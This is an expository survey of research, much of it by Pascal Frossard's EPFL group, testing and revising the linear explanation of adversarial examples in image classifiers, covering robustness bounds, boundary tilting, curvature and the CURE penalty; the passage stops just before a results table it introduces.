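# Pascal Frossard's group and the linear explanation of adversarial examples

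## The claim that adversarial examples come from linearity

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong but a person would not. The classifier is usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, and the change is often too faint to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They slightly changed the pixels of photographs that AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, had labelled correctly, and showed a set of near-identical copies that it labelled as ostriches.

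A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that adversarial examples arise because models respond too linearly to inputs with very many dimensions. This became known as the linear explanation. Pascal Frossard directs a signal-processing laboratory at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL). He tested and revised the linear explanation, first with Alhussein Fawzi, Omar Fawzi and Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, and later with Guillermo Ortiz-Jiménez and Apostolos Modas.

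### Boundaries, perturbations and attacks

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one label to another, and the distance from an input to that boundary is the input's margin. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, since each pixel holds three numbers. The image has an adversarial example nearby if the boundary is close to it in even one direction.

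How close an adversarial example is to the original image depends on how the perturbation is measured. The l2 norm of a perturbation is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a limit on it allows an attacker to alter every pixel, but none of them by much. A common test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs, allows each value to change by up to 8/255 of its range. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) compares networks under that limit. One ordinary network gets 94.78% of clean images right and none of the attacked ones, while one of the most robust networks gets 71.07% of the attacked images right.

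Attackers usually work from the loss, which training reduces and which measures how badly a network does on an input with a known label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Szegedy and co-authors had used a slow optimiser to look for the smallest l2 change that would produce a chosen label. Goodfellow and co-authors replaced the search with one step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every coordinate by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient there. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Aleksander Madry and colleagues used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes many small gradient steps and brings the result back within the size limit after each one. Adversarial training uses an attack as a defence by training the network on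 adversarial examples continually generated against its current weights.

### From pockets to dot products

Szegedy and colleagues had only guessed at the cause. They suggested that adversarial inputs form low-probability "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits. They also suggested that these pockets are dense, like the rational numbers among the reals, so one lies near virtually every test image. They also described a network's output as a highly nonlinear function of its input, and later writers summed up the guess as "extreme nonlinearity".

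Two of their own results fitted the pocket explanation badly. On MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 handwritten digits, an average distortion of 0.062 per pixel fooled their most accurate linear classifier, about the same as the 0.058 that fooled a network with two hidden layers. Adversarial examples also carried over between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Scaled up to a distortion of 0.1, examples made against one network caused a 43% error rate in another, while random noise of that size caused 2.7%. If the pockets were accidents of one network's fit, a second network would be unlikely to share them.

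The 2014 argument starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. Add a perturbation η and the score becomes w·x + w·η. If no coordinate may change by more than ε, the most damaging choice gives each coordinate of η the size ε and the sign of its weight. Every term in w·η is then positive. With n weights of average magnitude m, the score shifts by

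ε × m × n.

The shift grows with n, even though the limit ε stays the same. For a 224-by-224 colour image with ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, the shift is 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. (An ε of 0.007 is the smallest step in an 8-bit image as GoogLeNet, Google's 2014 image classifier, receives it.) In a logistic classifier, which turns a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e^−s), a shift of that size can raise an input's score from −5 to 5.5, and so its probability from 0.7% to 99.6%. Noise of the same size but with random signs would mostly cancel out.

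The size of the shift depends heavily on the value chosen for m. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that typical weights shrink as inputs get larger. Engineers usually start training with weights of size about 1/√n, so that signals keep their scale from layer to layer, and the shift then grows as ε√n. For the same image, m would be about 0.0026 and the shift about 2.7. That is still enough to change many decisions, but it is a quarter of the first figure, and the shift grows more slowly with dimension than in the 2014 paper.

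Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear models, are close to linear by design, because near-linear parts are easier to train. A ReLU unit passes positive signals unchanged and blocks negative ones, and a maxout unit returns the largest of several linear functions. If the loss is nearly linear in the input around an image, FGSM is nearly the best possible attack within its limit.

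### The experiments of 2014

The main evidence was that such a crude attack worked. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, a shallow softmax classifier (a linear model that converts ten scores into ten probabilities) got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A maxout network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changes of this size are plainly visible, but people can still read the digits easily. For perturbations too faint to see, the paper demonstrates the attack on GoogLeNet but reports no error rate.

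Goodfellow and co-authors also moved one digit along the FGSM direction by varying ε. The maxout network's ten scores were nearly piecewise linear in ε, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of values. This suggests that adversarial examples fill broad regions along a direction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they lie in fine pockets. However, the plot covers only one digit along one line, so it provides little evidence about how the network behaves in other directions.

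To explain why different models make the same mistakes, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that networks all come to resemble the linear classifier for the same data. They made adversarial examples against a maxout network and gave them to two other models: a softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored centre. Where both models erred, the softmax classifier picked the maxout network's wrong label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. Because the softmax classifier is linear, this gap favours a shared linear component. But 54.3% is also far above the roughly 11% expected if the nine wrong labels were equally likely. They concluded that linear behaviour is a major cause of the agreement but doesn't explain all of it.

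The RBF network got 55.4% of FGSM digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Goodfellow and co-authors took this as a sign that more strongly nonlinear models can resist adversarial examples. They then tried to build deeper models with quadratic units, but every one that was nonlinear enough to resist had a high error on its own training data. Adversarial training with FGSM did work, cutting the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left that error at 86% or more.

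### Three claims under one name

"Linearity" in this argument covers three claims that can be true or false separately.

- The linear-model claim: linear models are vulnerable if their inputs have enough dimensions.
- The near-linearity claim: deep networks are close enough to linear, around typical inputs, for one-step attacks to work.
- The remedy claim: more nonlinear models would resist better.

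Even if deep networks are nearly linear and vulnerable, making them more nonlinear might not help. The 2014 evidence for this remedy was thin. It rested on an RBF network that was still wrong more than half the time, and the successful defence used an ordinary maxout network. Later measurements found robust networks to be more locally linear than ordinary ones.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues have since proved the near-linearity claim for untrained two-layer networks with random weights, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021). For inputs of length √d in d dimensions, the output and its gradient both have roughly constant size, and the gradient hardly changes until the input has moved a distance comparable to √d. So a step of constant length along the gradient, about 1/√d of the input's length, flips the sign of the output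 with high probability. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to random networks with more layers. The proofs don't cover trained networks, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the damage from attacks on trained networks closely follows the size of the gradient, as it should if the linear part of the response dominates.

There is also evidence against the linear explanation. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts the regions that a straight line from an image crosses. Lines in the FGSM direction crossed significantly more regions than lines in random directions. The paper presents this as refuting the explanation's basic assumption, which seems too strong. The count rules out a single linear piece, but near-linearity requires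 only that the slope stay roughly the same. A line can cross many borders while the slope barely changes at each, as happens in the wide ReLU networks that Bubeck and colleagues analysed.

PGD is a harder problem for the claim. If a network's loss were exactly linear within the size limit, FGSM would already find the worst l-infinity perturbation, and further steps would gain nothing. Yet PGD still fools networks that have learned to withstand FGSM. Salvatore and colleagues reasonably count this against the linear explanation. Treating the loss as nearly linear explains why one step fools an ordinary network, but it fails for some networks trained against that step.

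### The tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016) challenged the linear-model claim most directly, in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They argued that the shift w·η grows with n, but so does the ordinary score w·x, provided the weights and pixels keep the same distributions, so the ratio of the two stays constant. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and again on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both versions had an error rate of 2.7%. The enlarged images had about fifty times as many dimensions, but the classifier was no easier to fool. Getting 99% of the digits wrong took an l2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, which is about 0.16 per pixel in each case.

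They also built a problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100-by-100 image was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise and weight the pixels in the right half equally. Pushing an image to the decision boundary turned its right half grey, so a person would also be undecided, and pushing it further produced a real member of the other class.

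Tanay and Griffin argue that the angle of a linear classifier's boundary makes it vulnerable. Images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. The boundary has to cross the sheet in the right place to separate the classes, but the data hardly constrain its slope in directions where images scarcely vary. It can therefore tilt until it lies almost flat against the sheet, close to every image. They measured the tilt relative to the nearest-centroid classifier, whose boundary runs midway between the two class averages and perpendicular to the line joining them. In one example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in another. Tilting the boundary along the second direction from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. If that direction is perpendicular to the line between the class averages, the same tilt brings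 the boundary about six times closer to them.

On MNIST, they controlled the tilt through regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. Under a strong penalty, the classifier tilted away from the nearest-centroid classifier by at most 5% of a right angle, and the perturbations that fooled it were large and looked like an average 3 minus an average 7. Under a weak penalty, the tilt reached 92% of a right angle, and the perturbations became faint and noise-like, similar to those that fool GoogLeNet. Their follow-up, *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018), states that for fixed training data, the distance to a linear classifier's adversarial examples depends only on the tilting angle.

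The black-and-white images are a counterexample to the 2014 claim that linear behaviour in high dimensions is *sufficient* for adversarial examples. The weaker claim that linear models can have them still holds, and the weakly regularised digit classifier is an instance. The two arguments about dimension are also more compatible than they first appear. The smallest change per coordinate that takes an input to a linear boundary is the size of its score (including any constant offset) divided by m × n, so extra dimensions make the classifier easier to fool only when the score grows more slowly than m × n. Enlarging a digit by interpolation almost guarantees that the score keeps pace, because each new pixel repeats what its neighbours already held.

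When higher resolution adds real detail, smaller distortions can be enough to fool a network. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution images to four sizes between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 and trained separate deep networks at each size. As resolution rose, the mean squared distortion needed for a 90% attack success rate against the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and more than 20 on AI-generated pictures. If the shift grew as √n, the factor would be 39, so the distortion fell as expected but by less than predicted. The experiment did not separate the effect of the data from that of the networks, and it included no purely linear classifier.

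Simon-Gabriel and colleagues come closest to reconciling the two sides. They proved that vulnerability grows as √n in almost all standard architectures at the start of training, and found that this growth persists afterwards but weakens, and eventually disappears, as regularisation gets stronger. Vulnerability therefore depends on both dimension and regularisation, which Tanay and Griffin used to control the tilt.

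Tanay and Griffin's extension to deep networks has less support. They hypothesized that deep networks overfit and that their curved boundaries tilt along low-variance directions in some equivalent way. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) adds the conjecture that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. But overfitting fits poorly with the transfer results of 2013, in which networks trained on separate sets of digits shared many of their mistakes. A tilt that came from the quirks of one training set should not carry over so well to a network trained on another.

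## What has been proved about linear and more flexible classifiers

Frossard's group answered the linear explanation in early 2015 with a mathematical analysis, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). The paper attributed adversarial examples to the "low flexibility" of classifiers compared with the difficulty of the task. Flexibility means the range of decision rules that a family of classifiers can express. For example, a linear classifier's boundary is always flat, while a quadratic classifier's can also be curved.

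Fawzi and colleagues presented their account as a departure from that of Goodfellow and co-authors, but the two overlap a good deal. A linear classifier is the clearest example of an inflexible one, and both groups expected more nonlinear models to resist adversarial examples better. To explain when a linear classifier is vulnerable, Goodfellow and co-authors pointed to the number of input dimensions, whereas Fawzi and colleagues pointed to how close together the two classes are. The 2015 theorems cover only linear and quadratic classifiers, so they leave open whether deep networks are nearly linear.

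### Two upper limits

Fawzi and colleagues defined the robustness of a two-class classifier as the average l2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. This definition doesn't use the true labels, so a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust, even though it is useless. Any limit on robustness therefore has to take the error rate into account.

For a linear classifier with no constant offset and two equally common classes, they proved that

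robustness ≤ ½ ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ + 2MR,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average inputs of the two classes, M is the largest norm of any input and R is the error rate.

The proof starts from the distance between an input x and the boundary, which is |w·x| / ‖w‖. If the classifier makes no errors, w·x is positive throughout one class and negative throughout the other, so the average distance is half of w·(μ₁ − μ₂) / ‖w‖, which is at most half the length of μ₁ − μ₂. A misclassified input enters the average with the wrong sign, and correcting the sign adds twice its distance from the boundary, or at most 2M.

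The formula for this limit does not include the number of dimensions. The limit also fits Tanay and Griffin's later argument about tilted boundaries. For an error-free classifier, the proof shows that the robustness equals half the distance between the class averages, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and the line joining them. The robustness therefore reaches the 2015 limit when the boundary is not tilted. In Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white images, with black as 0 and white as 1, the averages are about 71 apart, so the limit is about 35. This is the size of the change that turns the right half of an image grey.

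A quadratic classifier scores an input by a weighted sum of products of pairs of pixels, xᵀAx. For one that makes no errors on two equally common classes, the limit is

robustness ≤ 2 √(½ K ‖C₁ − C₂‖\*).

Here C₁ and C₂ are the classes' second moments, the tables of average products of every pair of pixels. The norm ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and K, which is at least 1, limits the imbalance between the largest positive and negative eigenvalues of A. Classification errors add another term under the root. Two classes can have the same average image but different second moments. Every error-free linear rule is then fragile, but the theorem does not rule out a robust quadratic one.

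Fawzi and colleagues call the class-dependent quantity in each limit the distinguishability of the classes. It measures how far apart the classes are, counting only the differences that a given family of classifiers can detect.

### Brightness and orientation

Their running example shows the difference on images of 2 by 2 pixels. One class has a vertical line and the other a horizontal line, with line pixels starting at 1 and background pixels at 0. They then add a small amount a, say 0.05, to every pixel in the vertical class and subtract it from every pixel in the horizontal class. A person would classify the images by the line's orientation and hardly notice the difference in brightness.

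A linear rule can use only the brightness. The most robust one adds up the four pixels, halves the sum and subtracts 1, which gives 0.1 for every vertical image and −0.1 for every horizontal one. It makes no errors, but a perturbation of length 0.1 can change any of its decisions. No error-free linear rule can do better. The average pixel is 0.55 in one class and 0.45 in the other, so the average images of the two classes are 0.2 apart, and robustness is limited to half that distance.

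The quadratic rule in the example can be written as a product of two differences:

(top left − bottom right) × (bottom left − top right).

A vertical line gives both differences the same sign and a score of 1, and a horizontal line gives them opposite signs and a score of −1. Adding the same amount to every pixel changes neither difference, so brightness doesn't affect the score. To change the decision, an attacker has to bring one of the differences to zero. The smallest perturbation that does this changes two pixels by a half each. It has length 0.71 and visibly breaks up the line.

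Both rules are error-free, but the quadratic one is seven times as robust. The quadratic theorem does not guarantee this robustness, because it only sets an upper limit. With K = 1, that limit is about 2.19, which is loose, since each image is only 1.43 away from the images of the other class and any error-free classifier must change its label within that distance.

### Tests on digits and photographs

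Fawzi and colleagues then trained support vector machines (SVMs), which look for the boundary with the widest margin, to tell handwritten 4s from 5s in MNIST and, separately, aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They scaled all images to length 1. For comparison, they measured the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class, which was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs.

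| Classifier | Test error, digits | Robustness, digits | Test error, photographs | Robustness, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic SVM | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic SVM | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| Wide RBF SVM | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| Narrow RBF SVM | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

On the digits, more flexible classifiers are broadly more robust. Narrowing an RBF kernel increases flexibility, much as raising the degree of a polynomial kernel does, and the narrow RBF classifier is four times as robust as the linear one. These figures may overstate the robustness of the nonlinear classifiers, though, because the search for the smallest perturbation can miss it and so overestimate the distance to the boundary.

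Flexibility hardly improves robustness on the photographs. The quadratic machine is slightly less robust than the linear one, and even the narrow RBF machine reaches only 0.06. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that none of the machines had captured the essence of the task. They thought better training might still produce a robust quadratic classifier, since the quadratic limit was 0.87.

That limit is weak support for the hope, because it is more than twice the distance between the classes. No classifier of any family can have an average robustness above 0.39 on these images if it makes no training errors. The quadratic limit for the digits, 1.4, is also well above the yardstick of 0.72. Both limits assume K = 1, the most favourable value, and even then the theorem adds nothing here to what the data already rule out.

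The linear limits are much tighter, at 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs, but these values apply only to classifiers that make no errors. The trained linear classifier misclassified 14.5% of its training photographs, and the error term for that rate adds about 0.29 to the limit. So the theorem shows that an accurate linear classifier must be fragile on these photographs, but it only loosely limits the robustness of the trained one.

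They also tested convolutional networks with one, two and three hidden layers on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, keeping the error near 35%. Adding a second layer clearly improved robustness, but adding a third barely helped, and adding more feature maps per layer made almost no difference. Two much deeper networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, could both be fooled on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by a perturbation of about 0.3% of an image's length. Networks of that size can express far more rules than a quadratic classifier, so "low flexibility" describes their problem poorly unless it refers to the rules they learn in practice.

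Fawzi and colleagues also disagreed with Goodfellow about the choice of norm. Goodfellow had argued in a 2015 lecture that the l-infinity norm was the better measure. He compared an l2 limit of 3.96, which lets a 3 turn into a 7, with an l-infinity limit of 0.14, which does not. Fawzi and colleagues replied that this l-infinity limit allows only a tiny fraction of the perturbations that the l2 limit does. Matching the two by volume would raise the l-infinity limit to about 0.3. They accepted that l-infinity probably suits MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but not every kind of image.

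### Random noise and flat boundaries

Fawzi and colleagues also explained why random noise does much less damage than adversarial perturbations of the same size. They proved that random noise must be about √d times as large as an adversarial perturbation to fool a linear classifier, where d is the number of dimensions. Only the part of a perturbation that points along w moves an input towards the boundary. An adversarial perturbation points entirely along w, but a random one has only about 1/√d of its length in that direction.

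Frossard's group measured robustness to random noise as the largest radius at which the noise changes the label with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.01 and a linear classifier in d dimensions, that radius is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the adversarial distance. Measurements on linear SVMs fit this range well. The digits have 784 dimensions, so the ratio should be between 9 and 30, and the measured ratio was about 12.

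The theorem makes precise how random signs cancel in Goodfellow's argument, but gives dimension a different role. It relates two distances without showing that either is small. If the boundary is far away, both are large, and a higher dimension only makes noise less harmful.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to curved boundaries. It also showed that if an attacker is restricted to a random subspace of m dimensions, the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier is about √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted minimum. With a random 1% of the dimensions, that is only ten times as long, which can still be hard to see. In one demonstration, Fawzi and his colleagues made a network label a flowerpot a pineapple by faintly overlaying copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016".

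The theorem requires the boundary between any two nearby labels to be fairly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measured flatness by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side without crossing it. This radius has to be at least 5d/m times the distance from the input to the boundary, or 500 times if the attacker can change only a random 1% of the dimensions. It has to be this large because a restricted attacker must move the input much further to reach the boundary, and even a gentle bend matters over that distance.

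They checked the prediction on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions. The measured distance averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. This is good but indirect evidence that the boundaries of trained networks are nearly flat near typical images, and it covers far more images and directions than the 2014 plot. It supports the near-linearity claim about the boundary's shape, but doesn't explain why the boundary is so close to the images.

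### A limit for every classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made assumptions about the data instead of restricting the classifier to particular families. Alhussein and Omar Fawzi wrote this paper with Hamza Fawzi, without Frossard. They suppose that a smooth generator produces each image from a latent vector, a list of d random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Smooth means that moving the latent vector by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance.

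If no class makes up more than half of the data, then for *any* classifier the share of images that a perturbation of size η can push across the boundary is at least

1 − 1.25 e^(−η²/2L²).

At η = 2L, this is 83%. If L is around 1, a typical image has a length of about √d, so the perturbation is small by comparison when there are many latent dimensions. The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a region holds half of a normal distribution, widening it by a few units makes it hold nearly all of the distribution, and a region with a flat edge gains probability most slowly.

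The most robust classifier for two equal classes therefore has a linear boundary in the latent space. Because the generator is usually nonlinear, the same boundary can be highly curved in pixel space. This qualifies the 2015 diagnosis. Flexibility helps if it lets the classifier follow the factors that generate the images, but a classifier that divides the latent space into a checkerboard is more flexible than a linear one and much less robust.

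The theorem also explains transfer without assuming that networks are linear. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the data, the guaranteed share of images with a perturbation that fools both is only 2δ lower than the guaranteed share for one classifier.

The limit is far too loose to explain why actual networks are fragile. Fawzi and colleagues estimated that perturbations of at most 10% of an image's length can move a quarter of CIFAR-10 images across any classifier's boundary. The measured figure was 0.02% for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The generator could also have produced the perturbed images in the proof, so some may really belong to the other class. A person would relabel those images too, so they would not be adversarial examples.

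### Random and trained ReLU networks

The proofs most favourable to Goodfellow's mechanism concern networks with random weights. Bubeck and colleagues called their one-step result for two-layer networks a "theoretical confirmation" of his hypothesis. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the others. A step of about 1/√d of the input's length is again enough, because these networks compute functions very close to linear.

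A random weight vector is almost perpendicular to any given input, so the score w·x is only about 1/√d of what it would be if the two were aligned. A correspondingly small step along w cancels it. Tanay and Griffin's objection that the score grows along with the shift does not apply here, because random weights are not aligned with the data. But Bartlett and colleagues also found that if the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random network computes almost the same output for every input and has no adversarial examples.

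Training aligns weights with data, so these proofs may not carry over to trained networks, a question Bartlett and colleagues left open. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) addresses it for two-layer ReLU networks. The training data are n nearly perpendicular inputs of length √d. A robust network exists for such data. It gives each example its own neuron, so changing a label takes a perturbation comparable in length to √d.

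Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, doesn't find that network. If it drives the loss to zero, it ends at a network that a perturbation of only about √(d/n) can fool. The same perturbation, with its sign reversed for one class, fools every network that training could reach, on every training example. The theorem requires n to be small compared with d, but in experiments the perturbation also fooled networks trained on much larger sets.

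In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) showed what such networks learn when the data form k clusters around perpendicular centres of length √d, with several clusters in each class. Starting from very small weights, gradient descent gives every neuron for a class nearly the same weights, an average of that class's cluster centres. The network then separates the classes as a linear classifier would. Each input's score comes from one cluster centre, but an attacker can move the input in a direction that combines all k centres, so a perturbation of about √(d/k) is enough to change the classification. A network with a neuron for each cluster would withstand perturbations comparable to √d.

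The 2015 linear limit gives the same figure. With two equally large classes, the class averages in this problem are 2√(d/k) apart, so no error-free linear classifier can have a robustness above √(d/k). Gradient descent thus finds a rule about as fragile as a linear classifier, even though the family it searches contains much more robust ones. On this evidence, Fawzi and colleagues were right that a more flexible rule can be far more robust, and Goodfellow and co-authors were right that trained networks can behave like linear ones. The fragility comes from which rule training selects, so a more expressive family would not by itself correct it.

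Li and colleagues also proved that if the labels name the cluster instead of just the class, gradient descent learns the clusters separately and the network becomes about as robust as possible. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on all ten labels withstood PGD attacks better on a two-class task than networks trained on two labels. The theorem assumes that the number of dimensions grows as the tenth power of the number of clusters, which requires far more dimensions than real images have. However, simulations with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions showed the same averaging.

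Training can be too slow even when it moves towards a robust solution. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied a network of two ReLU neurons trained on two points, at −1 and 1. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards the midpoint, where the margin is largest, but for almost every starting point the remaining gap shrinks only as 1/ln(t) after t steps. Halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion. Because its inputs are one-dimensional, the theorem can't explain why high-dimensional images are vulnerable. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect the same slow dynamics inside larger networks, but they have not proved it.

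## Curvature measurements and training for low curvature

In 2016 Frossard's group found that a single perturbation can fool a network on most images (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, *Universal adversarial perturbations*). They built such perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Whenever the current perturbation failed on a photograph, they added the smallest extra change that would fool the network, then brought the total back within a limit of 10 per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. The resulting perturbations changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. The one made for VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels on each of five other networks.

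*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) measured how the decision boundaries of two small convolutional networks bend near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, to see whether their shape near different images had anything in common. The boundaries were almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few, which were largely the same for different images. The group picked out 200 of these shared curved directions from a space of 3,072 dimensions. Random noise has about 25% of its length within those 200 directions, compared with 60% to 64% for adversarial perturbations and only about 10% for the difference between two ordinary images.

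Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, used the shared directions to explain why one perturbation works on so many images. They scaled distances so that every image lies 1 unit from the boundary. If the boundary bends towards the images with a curvature of at least κ along most directions in a shared m-dimensional subspace, a random vector from that subspace fools most images at a length of roughly

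1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ.

More curvature therefore means a smaller universal perturbation. On CIFAR-10, random vectors from the curved subspace fooled a network on nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length ordinary random noise needs.

The 2017 analysis attributed this vulnerability to large curvature, in contrast to "high linearity" and the group's own earlier explanations, low flexibility and flat boundaries. The analysis measures lengths relative to each image's distance from the boundary, so it explains why one direction works for many images but not why the boundary is so close to each of them.

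### Curvature before and after adversarial training

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) shifted from studying the decision boundary to studying the loss function, to find out how adversarial training changes its shape.

The Hessian of the loss is the matrix of second derivatives for every pair of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, it has 3,072 rows and 3,072 eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves along the matching eigenvector. If all the eigenvalues are zero, the loss is locally linear. The curvature profile is the sorted list of eigenvalues.

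Second derivatives describe an infinitely small neighbourhood, which is the wrong scale for a ReLU network. Inside each of its linear regions the scores have second derivatives of zero, even if the slope changes sharply at the next border. The group therefore compared gradients a finite distance apart:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h,

where H is the Hessian, ℓ the loss, z a direction and h the length of the step.

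Frossard's group took a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, after ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and trained it for another 20 passes through the data on adversarial examples from DeepFool, the group's method for finding very small perturbations. The curvature, averaged over 100 test images, fell sharply. The same happened on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, after 10 passes.

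Attacks on the two CIFAR-10 networks provide a separate check on linearity, because extra attack steps don't lower accuracy further if the loss is linear. With changes of up to 4/255, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under single-step FGSM but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. The fine-tuned network kept 61.0% and 56.9%. The extra steps lowered accuracy by 37.8 percentage points for the original network and 4.1 for the fine-tuned one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noted that the more robust network is, paradoxically, easier to attack in one sense, since the simplest method does almost as well as the strongest.

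These figures give the near-linearity claim mixed support. A single gradient step fooled the ordinary network on more than half of the images. But it failed on over a third, even though nearly all of those images had an adversarial example within the same limit.

### How curvature affects the smallest perturbation

The paper's theorem relates the smallest l2 perturbation to three quantities. The loss gap c is the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, g is the length of the gradient, and ν is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. If the loss is quadratic near the image, a perturbation of length r can raise it by at most

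g r + ½ ν r².

The label can't change until this reaches c. Solving for r gives a lower limit on the smallest perturbation:

(g/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

Moving the image along the top eigenvector gives an upper limit of the same form, but with only the part of the gradient along that eigenvector. If the gradient and the eigenvector are parallel, the two limits are equal and give the exact distance.

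If the gradient and the loss gap are both 1 in that case, the smallest perturbation has length 1 with no curvature, 0.5 with a curvature of 4, and 0.33 with a curvature of 12. Real networks come fairly close to the parallel case. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the top eigenvector averaged 0.43 in the original network and 0.90 after fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. With a cosine of 0.43 and a curvature of 12, the limits would still be close together, at 0.33 and 0.37.

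If the gradient is 10 and the curvature is 0, the smallest perturbation has length 0.1, less than a third of the distance in the most curved example. A linear loss can therefore still be fragile if it is steep. At this slope, raising the curvature to 12 would only shorten the distance to 0.095. Curvature makes a large difference only when 2νc is large compared with g².

With zero curvature, the distance is c/g. The 2014 claim about linear models concerns this case, with many small weights adding up to a steep slope. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that robustness also depends on the gradient, and claimed a benefit from low curvature only when the other quantities stay fixed.

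### The CURE penalty

Adversarial training might reduce curvature only as a by-product of whatever makes networks robust. To test this, the group reduced curvature directly with a penalty called CURE (curvature regularization).

The natural penalty is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random directions z. Estimating it well would take many directions, most of them wasted, because only a few eigenvalues are large. Since the gradient tends to point in a highly curved direction, the group used just one: the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1. This is also the direction of an FGSM attack. Replacing Hz by the difference between two gradients, and leaving out the constant 1/h², gives the penalty

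‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

They added a multiple of this penalty to the ordinary loss and trained an existing network for 20 more passes, increasing the step h over the first five. CURE makes the gradient at the shifted point match the gradient at the image. Unlike adversarial training with FGSM, it does not train the network to label the shifted point correctly. The penalty takes two gradient computations, whereas a strong attack needs around ten.

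The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10. The attack was 20-step PGD with changes of up to 8/255. WideResNet is a larger residual network than ResNet-18.

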